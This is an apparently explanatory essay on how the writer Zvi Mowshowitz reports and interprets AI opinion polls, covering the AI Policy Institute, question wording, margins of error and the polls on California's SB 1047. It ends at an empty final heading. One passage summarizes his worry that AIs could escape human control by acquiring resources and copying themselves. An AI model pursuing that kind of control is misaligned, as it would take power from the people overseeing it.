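# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI Public Opinion Polls

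## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and which AI polls does he write about?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence (AI) in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes it on Substack and cross-posts it to LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. His weekly posts often report opinion polls on how many Americans fear AI, how many want the government to regulate it, and how they feel about particular bills. Many of these polls come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which also campaigns for regulation, and critics have accused it of slanting its questions. Others accept the results but doubt that they matter much, since few voters count AI among their main concerns.

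Mowshowitz writes full time. In *AI #78* (August 2024), he explained that he ran the blog unpaid for several years, until a few anonymous donors offered unconditional support. He adds that they have never tried to influence his decisions. His greatest concern is that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for people deciding where to donate, Mowshowitz (2025) describes his own priority as groups "helping ensure AI does not kill everyone".

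On most other subjects he wants less regulation. He leads a small nonprofit, Balsa Research, whose first target is the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. After that he hopes to loosen environmental review and get more housing built. He writes in the same guide that innovation is good "in almost all contexts", and he is dismayed that people who share this outlook fight hardest against rules for AI, the one place where he thinks they are deeply wrong. But he also calls the European Union's AI Act "not a good bill", and in August 2024 he found the wording of a US Senate bill on election deepfakes ludicrously broad. So he doesn't automatically welcome a poll in which the public favors regulating AI. One reason he gives for polling is to guard against the places where the public wants "dumb interventions".

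He is known in policy debates largely for his close reading, as with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, and which the governor vetoed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was skeptical of the bill at first. He came out in support of it in his post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, relying on Mowshowitz's account of what it contained.

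### How a poll appears in the weekly posts

Each weekly post is a long digest under headings that mostly recur. Mowshowitz's *AI #76*, from early August 2024, has more than two dozen, including "They Took Our Jobs", "Rhetorical Innovation" and "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He places polls by subject. A poll about a bill would naturally go under "The Quest for Sane Regulations", which covers legislation, though two weeks later SB 1047 had four headings of its own.

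Mowshowitz usually gives a poll's main figures, quotes someone's account or reaction, sometimes for several paragraphs, and then gives his verdict, which may be a single sentence or a joke. The quoted passages carry the speaker's name but run straight into his own prose, so readers can easily mistake someone else's view for his.

A survey in *AI #76* shows the pattern on a small scale. OpenAI had built a watermarking tool, which slightly alters how ChatGPT picks its next word and so leaves a pattern that only software can detect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had held the tool back for a year. Mowshowitz begins with the commercial reason, which is that watermarking would put off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users. He then quotes the newspaper's account of a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by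 four to one. He also mocks a Stanford researcher's claim that the sun is likelier to evaporate tomorrow than such a detector is to be wrong about a term paper. Mowshowitz concludes that loyal users often dislike watermarking while others want it, and says he has "a hunch" why. Evidently he means that some of those users pass the text off as their own. He thinks it damning for OpenAI to withhold a working tool because identifying ChatGPT's text would hurt business.

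The hunch may well be right, but the two figures are not evidence of anyone's motives. They also conflict less neatly than the verdict implies, since a person can like the idea of detection and still be put off a product that includes it. Mowshowitz does not ask how OpenAI worded its questions or whom it surveyed, though he was working from a newspaper's summary of internal documents.

He does take the problem of wording seriously. Earlier in the same post, he reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could predict the results of survey experiments with a correlation of 0.85 across 70 studies, where 1 would be perfect. He suggests using such a model to simulate five versions of a questionnaire and see how the answers change, which could yield "wording-adjusted" results. This would give some idea of how much phrasing affects the answers, though someone would still have to decide which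 version was fair.

### The pollsters

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023, and its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, is unusually direct about the purpose of its polling. The announcement describes AIPI's central task as showing that ordinary people have "valid concerns about the future of AI" and want their representatives to regulate it. It says the field lacked an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI would fill that role and "pressure lawmakers to take action".

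The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has since softened its description of itself. On its website it now calls itself an independent research organization, and Colson runs a separate nonprofit, the AI Policy Network, for lobbying. But AIPI has not stopped advocating. Its appeal for donations, once titled *Help us Advocate for Regulating AI*, was later retitled *Help us Advocate for Government Action on AI*, and in both versions AIPI calls itself a "research and advocacy think tank".

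An organization that sets out to demonstrate a conclusion has an incentive to ask the questions most likely to support it. Its percentages can still be accurate, and AIPI publishes its question wording and full results, so outsiders can check both. The incentive probably affects which questions AIPI asks and which answers go into the press release more than it affects the percentages.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gets its money from donors who share its aims. In a 2026 funding appeal, it put its budget for the year at $3.87 million, with about a quarter going to polling, research and events. Its largest named source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises on grants by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000 for AIPI, more than the $1.12 million AIPI spent that year.

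Mowshowitz helped decide that grant as one of three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track", which accounted for $584,000 of the total. The fund does not publish how much each evaluator favored. He is open about the role, and his donor guide grew out of it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and its 2025 edition, he gives AIPI his highest confidence rating but calls it a "motivated pollster" whose early wording had worried him a little. So he reads AIPI's polls as a critic of some of its methods who also shares its central fear and has helped to fund it.

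YouGov is a commercial polling company that AIPI commissioned to field its first survey, of 1,001 voters in July 2023. YouGov also polls on AI without AIPI, and did so before that survey. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) was trying to replicate a YouGov poll on AI risk. In a later survey, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI, and the most common answer it reported was "cautious", at 54%.

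AIPI now writes and runs its own surveys on panels from Cint, a marketplace for online respondents. To show that these panels are sound, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cites a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions word for word and got results that "tracked closely". This gives some reassurance about the respondents but none about the questions, because a slanted question would skew both firms' results in the same way.

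Pew Research Center and Gallup are less involved in the policy fight. Both recruit people at random to join a standing panel, whereas Cint and YouGov rely mainly on people who sign up. Both also repeat questions over the years, which allowed Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) to report a change that a single poll could not show, in which party doubts the government's ability to regulate AI. A newer project, *Americans on AI*, gives the same questionnaire every two weeks to a recruited panel run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

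### What a reader needs in order to judge a poll

The topline is the overall percentage giving each answer, before any breakdown by party, age or other group. On one AI Policy Institute (AIPI) results sheet, *AIPI Survey*, the topline for calling the regulation of AI extremely important is 37% of 1,053 respondents. The figure is 40% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 29% among Republicans. It helps to check the results sheet as well as the announcement, because announcements can be inconsistent. AIPI's launch release puts the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in its opening lines and at 86% in its list of findings.

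The margin of error describes how far a poll's result may differ from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) often reports wider margins of error than random samples of the same size would give. Its national poll of January 2024 had 1,021 respondents and a margin of 5.1 points. Its California poll of August 2024 had 1,000 respondents and a margin of 4.9 points, the same as a random sample of 400 people would give. The reason is probably weighting. When too few people from a group respond, the pollster counts those who did more heavily, which makes the results less precise.

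Suppose a poll with a margin of about ±5 points finds 59% in favor of a bill and 20% against, with the rest unsure.

- Support could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 64%.
- Applying the same five points to the opposition gives a range of 15% to 25%.
- The lead is 39 points. Its own margin is larger than five, because an error that raises one side tends to lower the other. For a sample equivalent to 384 random people, which is what ±5 implies, it works out at about ±8, so the lead lies somewhere between 31 and 47 points.

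Even 54 to 25 is more than two to one, so sampling error cannot plausibly reverse a result like this. Small differences between groups could more easily be due to sampling error. AIPI's June 2026 survey had about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduces their precision as much as it does the full sample's, their figures have a margin of error of roughly ±7 points.

This arithmetic assumes random selection, which most AI polls do not use. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote, but they cannot be sure this corrects for other differences between volunteers and everyone else. People who spend their spare time on online surveys might well have different views on a subject like AI. A recruited panel reduces this problem but does not remove it, because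 many of the people invited decline.

Wording can change poll results more than sampling error does. In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick between stated options, often with an argument attached to each, so support for one option depends on the alternative. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 57% chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included safety requirements and job protections, 38% chose the same ban, worded identically.

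Offering a middle option can matter as much. In AIPI's first survey, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Another 2023 poll, by the firm Public First and listed by the research group AI Impacts, let people say development should continue at around the same pace. In that poll, 39% chose the middle option and 33% chose slowing. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a third survey that year, in which 49% thought development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. The samples and phrasing differed too, but the middle option probably explains a good part of the gap.

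Critics sometimes call such questions push polls. Campaign professionals traditionally use the term for a smear campaign disguised as a survey, with little interest in the answers. In arguments over AI polling, it more loosely means a real survey whose wording steers people toward the answer its sponsor wants. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) rejects the charge, and for one poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, it agreed on the wording with an opponent of the bill.

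Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote or act, not which side they take. People can hold a view on an issue without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. AIPI conceded in its launch announcement that AI was less salient than other political topics. Mowshowitz also accepts this, and in both editions of his donor guide he agrees with those who say the public's views on AI are weakly held.

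## What does he say the public wants, and do the polls bear him out?

Mowshowitz has written since 2023 that Americans are worried about AI and don't trust the companies building it to regulate themselves. The polls mostly support this. They offer weaker support for the conclusion some readers draw, that the public wants AI stopped, and little evidence that most people share his reasons for concern. It helps to consider these opinions separately, because someone can worry about AI without wanting it slowed, or want it slowed without supporting any particular rule.

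### What he has said about the polls

The AI Policy Institute launched in August 2023 with a survey in which 72% of respondents favored slowing AI and 83% believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz covered the survey that week in *AI #24*, writing that people are worried and "do not trust the companies to regulate themselves". He reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, while 14% were opposed. He also compared how many people in different countries trusted their governments to regulate AI. The figure was 49% in the United States, close to Japan and Britain, but 86% in China and 70% in India. He called these results an "excellent showing for the American public all around."

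That verdict is a grade, which he seems to give partly for distrust. He was less enthusiastic about the new institute. He thought it might fill a niche by polling extensively and publicizing the results, but saw no sign that it understood anything else well.

A week later, in *AI #25*, Mowshowitz shared a chart of the YouGov results under his regular heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". In the table of contents, he adds the comment "Quite a lot of people" to that heading. The heading would overstate the 83% figure, at least, because a catastrophe can fall far short of killing everyone, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still agree that AI "could" cause one.

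By March 2026 his language was stronger. He wrote in a weekly post that "the evidence for Americans being hostile to AI is overwhelming" and that the problem seemed to be getting worse. He was recommending an essay by Will Manidis, who has spent his career in AI and warned that opponents might soon attack the industry's infrastructure. As evidence of public anger, Manidis cited polling figures in the present tense: 72% of voters want to slow AI down, 82% do not trust technology executives to regulate it, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans prefer a careful approach.

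The first two of those figures date from the summer of 2023, so they were more than two and a half years old when Manidis used them. The 75% comes from another AIPI poll, which the institute conducted one late June and shared with *Time*, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. That poll was at least eight months old by then. Mowshowitz did not repeat the numbers, but he sent his readers to them without a warning about their age.

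The old figures may still be roughly right, but they cannot support the claim that hostility is growing. They come from different questions, and pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to measure a trend.

### Are people worried?

Americans were uneasy about AI before AIPI existed. In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% of adult citizens were very concerned that AI might end the human race, and another 28% were somewhat concerned. One in ten thought this was impossible. A commenter on the forum post *New survey* pointed out that YouGov had changed the poll after criticism of an earlier version and got almost the same result. Another firm, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar answers.

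In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,228 people a more general question in a poll for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, 25% were more excited, and the rest were neutral. Democrats and Republicans differed little, with 48% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans more concerned.

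This is a clear lean toward concern, by two to one, but "hostile" is a strong word for it. Only 24% chose the stronger answer, "mostly concerned", and half the sample was either neutral or excited. YouGov's 2026 survey also suggests that the public is more wary than angry, since "cautious" was the most common feeling about advances in AI. These polls are good evidence for Mowshowitz's claim if he means that far more Americans dislike where AI is going than like it, but not if he means that most of them are strongly against AI.

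### Do they want AI slowed, or stopped?

The share of people who want AI slowed depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In 2023 it ranged from 33% in Public First's poll to 72% in AIPI's. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 56% agreed with a message in favor of slowing AI and 35% with one against, according to AI Impacts' review of surveys.

The polls best support his claim that few people want AI to go faster. Only 11% of Public First's respondents wanted to accelerate, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 2.5% thought development was too slow. A politician who promised to speed AI up would have started with few supporters. It is less certain that a majority wanted it slower, since neither survey found one.

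Support for stopping is weaker still. AIPI's January 2025 poll compared three policies in pairs. "No regulation" would place no requirements on developers, and the law would deal only with people who misused AI. "Safety mandates" would require companies to take safety and security measures, and to have a government board certify that they had accounted for extreme risks before they released their most advanced models. The "ban" would prevent anyone from building AI systems larger than existing ones until further research showed that it was safe.

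| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Ban or no regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Safety mandates or ban | 58% | 20% | 22% |

The results give a consistent order, with mandates first, the ban second and no regulation last. A ban beats no regulation but loses to strict mandates by almost three to one. In that second pairing, 25% of Republicans chose the ban, compared with 16% of Democrats.

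The news coverage made the ban sound more popular and more drastic than it was. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that without safeguards the public would rather "halt AI development entirely". The option AIPI described was a temporary ban on systems larger than any then in existence, and companies could have kept improving and selling smaller ones. Only 48% chose it, and a third of the sample had no opinion.

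Mowshowitz does not call for an immediate halt, because he still sees some chance that the present course works out and because a pause would give more leverage to a government he does not trust to use it well. In March 2026 he described continuing as now as "Plan A" and a pause as "Plan B". He thought Plan A would probably fail, and wanted to prepare for a pause and to know when one was necessary. He disagreed with activists who welcome anything that stops an AI company, including government attacks on it. On AIPI's figures, the public does not favor an immediate halt either, but its reason is that it prefers regulation.

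### Which rules do they support?

Most people favor government involvement in AI when pollsters ask about it in general terms. Gallup (2025), working with Telescope, reported that vast majorities of adults in every party thought the government at least partly responsible for addressing AI's potential harms. This is a helpful check on AIPI's polling, but the position is easy to agree with, since a person can hold it and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

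Ipsos, a commercial pollster, got a similar result in 2023 with a harder question. When it asked which was the bigger risk, 75% chose the unchecked development of AI and 21% chose government regulation slowing it down. This is evidence from outside AIPI that people do not mind some slowdown in AI development.

Support varies by rule. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, 68% supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies developing advanced AI, to stop foreign adversaries from stealing it, and 9% opposed them. When AIPI repeated the question with an argument for each side, support fell only to 64%. A proposal to ban exporting powerful models to potential adversaries had 63% in favor and 15% against.

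Support was lower for proposals about institutions. AIPI found that 56% supported giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that wrote voluntary standards, a permanent basis in law, with a 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. When AIPI described an actual bill that would do this and also fund testing facilities, prizes and shared datasets, support fell to 47% and 38% were unsure. A plan for a private foundation to support the federal standards agency had 43% support, with almost as many unsure.

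Most respondents had probably not thought about that foundation before a pollster mentioned it. The pattern suggests that people readily back a rule when they can see what it protects them from, and lose interest as the proposal becomes more administrative. Real legislation consists largely of administrative detail, which limits how much Mowshowitz or anyone else can claim from the polls.

The preference for rules over none looks more solid. The AI Policy Institute reported in June 2026 that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. Even the 7% who chose no regulation in 2025 may be an overestimate. AI Impacts suspected that surveys on AI get an unusually large share of careless or joking answers, after between 6% and 22% of respondents agreed in 2023 that AI was already smarter than humans.

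### The public's reasons and his own

Mowshowitz is mainly afraid that humans will lose control of AI. He wrote in *AI #24* that this could happen through a deliberate takeover, but he did not think it would require one. AIs might be better than people at acquiring resources and making copies of themselves. If putting AIs in charge made a company or a country more competitive, competition could put them in control of more and more of the world "rather quickly".

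AIPI mostly asked about things other than extinction or AI escaping human control, and none of the twelve questions in its January 2025 poll mentions either. The description of safety mandates refers to bioweapons and cyberattacks, which are ways people might misuse AI. Asked to choose a priority, 52% of respondents picked keeping powerful models away from America's enemies and 27% picked giving developers freedom to innovate. In the poll behind the 75% figure, respondents likewise chose between moving quickly and preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could exploit.

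He is often calmer about misuse than these answers suggest the public is. In the same August 2023 post where he praised the American public, he discussed an article by Alan Finkel, who wanted controls on AI modeled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Finkel's case rested entirely on what bad people might do with the technology. Mowshowitz liked the remedy but called those threats "highly tolerable ones, when compared to potential benefits". He took the same view of scam calls and deepfakes in *AI #84* (October 2024), explaining that he downplays them because society can adjust after the damage starts to show, and "the right number of scam calls is not zero". He makes an exception for the few pieces of knowledge that would help someone build an engineered pathogen or a nuclear weapon, which he considers a real problem.

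He differs from the public on jobs in a similar way. He does care about them, and in *AI #11* (May 2023) he backed the Hollywood writers' strike and urged the writers to get rules on AI in place before studios tried to replace them. But in *AI #100*, published the week of AIPI's January 2025 poll, Mowshowitz thought that if AI automated 30% of current tasks by 2030 and then stopped, people would be "vastly richer" and back to roughly full employment by 2035. He is scared instead of the case where AI can do everything. In the same post he quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who said he had seen polls in which much of the public expected technology to put everyone out of work within a decade. Mowshowitz adds no figures of his own.

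Some of the public does share his fear to some degree. In 2023, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 27% of voters in Jain's 2026 report thought extinction likely. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Of the policies in these polls, this one most closely addresses what he worries about, though a person could want an off switch for many reasons.

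He noticed the difference early and seemed relaxed about it. Right after the 2023 figures, he wondered whether people like him were overcomplicating the subject. He linked to a twelve-second video that argues, in effect, for distrusting AI because we can't understand it or fight it. He wrote that regular people think about things differently, and "someone else (not me!) has to speak their language".

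That may be too relaxed, because people's reasons affect which policies will satisfy them. A voter who fears for his job might settle for retraining or generous unemployment benefits, while one who fears China might want tight export controls and a faster American program. Neither response would address the risk that a California company builds a system it cannot control. Mowshowitz came close to this point in *AI #25*, when he discussed Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection. Suleyman wanted strict international regulation because dangerous systems might spread to the wrong people. Mowshowitz was glad that Suleyman had reached a similar position without believing that AI itself could cause extinction, but warned that without that belief "the calculus would be very different". That warning also applies to most of the people in AIPI's majorities.

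### Does he think popularity makes a policy right?

Mowshowitz doesn't appear to take his views on AI from the public. When he praised the public in a 2023 post, he already believed AI was dangerous and gave Americans credit for noticing. In the same post, he discussed an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company was looking into "more participatory processes" for choosing the principles that guide its AI. Mowshowitz responded, "no no no, stop it". He wanted experts to design every detail of the process so that it reached the right answers, and he thought social pressure would ruin it.

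He also thinks most people know little about AI. In *AI #100* he quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who complained that many people will not spend twenty seconds trying a chatbot before deciding what it can't do. Mowshowitz proposed changing "many" to "most". It would be odd for him to also treat majority opinion as an authority on how to regulate the technology.

Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, makes a more democratic argument. He told Transformer that party leaders are free to go against their constituents on AI but ought to know what those constituents want. For Colson, then, the polls are themselves a reason for politicians to act. Mowshowitz supports regulation because of the danger from AI, and to him the polls matter mainly as evidence of whether it can pass. If most Americans turned against regulating AI, he would presumably want a good law just as much but think it harder to get.

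## How does he answer the charge that the questions are slanted?

Mowshowitz agrees that AIPI slants its questions a little. He doesn't think this explains the results, because Americans consistently favor regulating AI, including in surveys by other pollsters. He is largely right about which way opinion leans. But wording greatly affects the size of the majorities, and in polls on SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, it turned support for the bill into opposition.

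### The charge

AIPI wants AI regulated and writes its own questions, some of which make caution very hard to reject. In *AI #72* (July 2024), Mowshowitz quotes *Time* magazine's account of a forced choice in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and hostile countries. The alternative was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

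Hardly anyone favors arming terrorists, and a respondent who wanted a fast program with good security couldn't say so. The 75% is therefore weak evidence of how much speed people would give up for safety. Another question in the same poll made a stronger case for speed by mentioning competition with China. Caution still led, but with a much smaller share: 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build quickly and gain a decisive advantage over China.

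Respondents may also give the answer they think the pollster wants. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, a post about polling practice, suggests checking whether a respondent could guess the question writer's views. If so, answers will tend to shift toward those views. The post also urges advocacy groups to let their pollsters write the questions. AIPI is its own pollster, so it has no outside professional to object to its wording.

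Other AI polls have drawn the same criticism. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks a survey by a different firm, Blue Rose Research, for "leading questions and false choices". ITIF, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, called that survey a campaign tool but accepted that the public's anxieties about AI are real. The two views are consistent, since a slanted question may exaggerate an opinion people already hold.

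### What Mowshowitz concedes

In *AI #72*, Mowshowitz asked whether AIPI was slanting the wording and order of its questions, and answered "not egregiously, but not zero either". He based this on AIPI's earlier surveys, because AIPI had not yet posted the details of the new one, and he promised to look when it did. He still wrote that such polls show "definitively" that the public is suspicious and fearful of AI. That is a strong word to use before reading the new questions, though he was drawing on a series of polls and not only this one.

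He returned to the subject in *AI #73*, the next weekly post, after YouGov published its own poll. He called AIPI "a potentially biased source", whereas YouGov seemed to him "as neutral as it gets". But he also described YouGov's item as a "when you put it that way" question, meaning that its phrasing made opposition to regulation sound extreme. This didn't trouble him, because he thinks the position is extreme and its supporters are merely loud.

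In the same passage he quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI policy, who argued that similar results from other pollsters should make people more confident in AIPI's. Mowshowitz seems to agree. The argument is reasonable, provided the other pollsters asked different questions.

His most careful comments come from *AI #77* (August 2024), where he covered an AIPI poll on SB 1047. He warned that with this source "one must be careful to look at wording", and linked to the full results. AIPI had asked about several amendments that the AI company Anthropic wanted, and found the public against them. He considered the most important result to be that respondents preferred enforcement before any harm occurred to enforcement after a catastrophe, by 69% to 17%. He checked that question's wording and found it "quite fair".

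Mowshowitz then went further and conceded that, having looked at many surveys, he thought the public would support AI regulations "well beyond what I think would be wise", without knowing whether the rules were well designed. If that is right, even a perfectly worded poll could not show that SB 1047 was a good bill, because the same people might have backed a bad one. He didn't claim that it could, and went on to defend the bill on its contents, calling it unusually well crafted and "remarkably light touch".

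### Three polls on one bill

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 at least six times between May and September 2024. Three of those polls show how much the answers depended on the bill's description.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published the wording and results of its July poll as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce then promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, reported more opposition to the bill than support in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September, AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI presented this collaboration as a response to criticism of earlier polling.

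| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency, and fine "small startup companies" that ignore "orders from state bureaucrats" | Require safety protocols and audits, create a state board, and let the attorney general sue |
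| Arguments given | Supporters' first, then opponents' | Opponents' only | Opponents' first, then supporters' |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral | The remaining 13% |

Support led opposition by 39 points in July and trailed it by 18 in the Chamber's poll. Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large, and a change in public opinion is very unlikely to. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran another poll in early August, close to the Chamber's dates of August 9 to 12, and found 65% in favor and 25% against. The Chamber's decision to limit its sample to likely voters does not explain the difference either, since AIPI and Ball did the same.

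That leaves the questions. The Chamber's differed from the others in several ways.

- It gave no reason for the bill. Respondents learned that companies might pay fines and leave the state, but read nothing about cyberattacks, biological weapons or safety.
- It misdescribed who would pay. As Mowshowitz stressed in *AI #77*, the bill had "zero impact" on models that cost less than $100 million to train, which is far beyond a small startup's budget.
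- Rosenblatt lists it straight after a question about the benefits of AI, which mentioned $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years. The state had about 18 million jobs at the time. Respondents who had just read this then read that the bill could drive jobs away.
- It offered "neutral" where AIPI's July poll offered "not sure". People with mild views might choose "neutral" more readily, but this probably mattered least, as similar shares chose the two options.

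The polls differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them how much each difference affected the results. A pollster could find out by giving random groups of respondents different versions of a poll, an experiment Mowshowitz had suggested simulating with GPT-4.

The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the Chamber's full wording and published it in The American Prospect in August 2024. A Chamber spokeswoman told him the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but that does not justify the reference to small startups. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Scott Alexander made the same complaint that October in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, with a parody in which the pollster asks whether people support a horrible bill. Both men wanted the bill to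 pass, but their criticism is fair.

AIPI's July question was better, though it was also slanted. Few people would excuse a company that caused a catastrophe and "did not take appropriate precautions", and the phrase leaves out the hard question of which precautions are appropriate. But AIPI gave the opponents' case more sentences than the supporters' and put it last. Respondents read that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and fall hardest on small and open-source developers. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told Lovely that AIPI's was "a much fairer question" than the Chamber's.

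The poll with Ball is the best evidence that AIPI's wording did not create the majority. Ball was a determined opponent of the bill, and in *AI #78* Mowshowitz had concluded that Ball would find reasons to oppose any similar California bill, however light. The version Ball helped write added audits, a new regulator and lawsuits to the description and put the opponents' arguments first. Support led by 37 points, almost the same margin as in July. Ball had agreed to the question, though it wasn't perfect, since it gave the bill's official name, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation", and ended with the supporters' call for safety precautions.

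### How firm was the support?

The same polls also include results much less favorable to the bill. In July, AIPI asked whether respondents' own state representatives should vote for SB 1047. Only 47% said yes, compared with the 59% who had supported the bill at the start of the survey. Opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%, while the share who weren't sure rose to 38%. Support was still about three times as high as opposition, so people had not turned against the bill. Many respondents seem to have liked the bill as described but hesitated to tell a legislator how to vote.

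Another question in that survey shows how answer options can hide this hesitation. AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right". Some of them must have been among the 38% who had no view on how their representatives should vote, and "just right" was the natural choice for someone without an opinion.

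Support also varied by provision. In July, 74% favored requiring safety measures to prevent "hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", and 5% were opposed. A new state division to oversee compliance had 53% support, with a third unsure. AIPI included the rule's purpose in the safety-measures question and gave no opposing argument for these items.

The September poll added a question that was closer to a real campaign. AIPI and Ball summarized each side's case again and told respondents who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, while the opponents included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. On this question, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill on the first question, but only 50% sided with the supporters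 here, while 32% sided with Pelosi and the other opponents.

The drop suggests that prominent opponents could have cut into the bill's lead, especially when they came from the voters' own party. It does not prove that a fifth of the bill's supporters had changed their minds, because this question was different from the first. If SB 1047 had gone to a statewide vote, the 15-point lead would probably have predicted the result better than the 37-point one.

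### How he used the polls in the SB 1047 debate

Mowshowitz was less careful with these numbers when he was arguing for SB 1047. In *AI #72*, a few paragraphs after asking whether AIPI slanted its questions, he told readers that the bill had "75%+ popular support in surveys", without naming a survey. The most likely source is a poll from May 2024. Lovely reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned it. A memo titled *California Likely Voter Survey* gives what appears to be the same result, with 77% supporting the bill and 55% strongly supporting it. If this was his source, he was more cautious about a pollster that favored regulation than about a group sponsoring the bill. AIPI's July poll, which gave respondents arguments from both sides, found 59% support, 18 points lower.

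In the same post, he described public opinion as "remarkably united regardless of party". The national poll he had just discussed supports this, but AIPI's July poll in California does so only partly. In that poll, 71% of Democrats favored the bill, while Republicans split 44% in favor and 33% against. A sample of 1,000 Californians contains too few Republicans for an 11-point lead among them to be reliable. By September the parties were closer, with 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in favor.

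Mowshowitz relied on the polls most in *AI #78*, a week after advising readers to check AIPI's wording. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, had pointed out that many academics, companies and associations still opposed the bill. Mowshowitz replied that it had "large majority support" among both the public and tech workers, and that much of the vocal opposition came from business interests. Later in the post he called the bill "actually really popular". He did not mention the polls' wording or say that most of the evidence came from groups that wanted the bill to pass.

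He put support among tech workers at "roughly 65-25". AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, which announced the July poll, gives 64% to 17%. His numbers match the early-August result for all voters, so he may have confused the two or used another breakdown. Either way, a statewide sample of 1,000 would include relatively few tech workers, so their exact split is uncertain.

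This does little to weaken his reply to Lofgren. She had suggested that opposition was broad, so he only needed to show that most Californians leaned toward the bill when they heard both sides. The poll with Ball later supported this. The same polling would be much weaker evidence that the bill was well designed, because few respondents can have known its details. In *AI #77*, he relayed a report that only 24% of people asked about SB 1047 were confident it would not affect older AI models, though the bill almost certainly exempted all of them.

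He did not use the polls to decide what the bill should contain either. Respondents to AIPI's early-August poll opposed the changes Anthropic wanted, but legislators then made many of them, including limits on penalties before any harm occurs. Mowshowitz thought the new version would do less good overall but had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks and was more likely to pass, and he continued to support it.

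### Does the result survive a change of wording?

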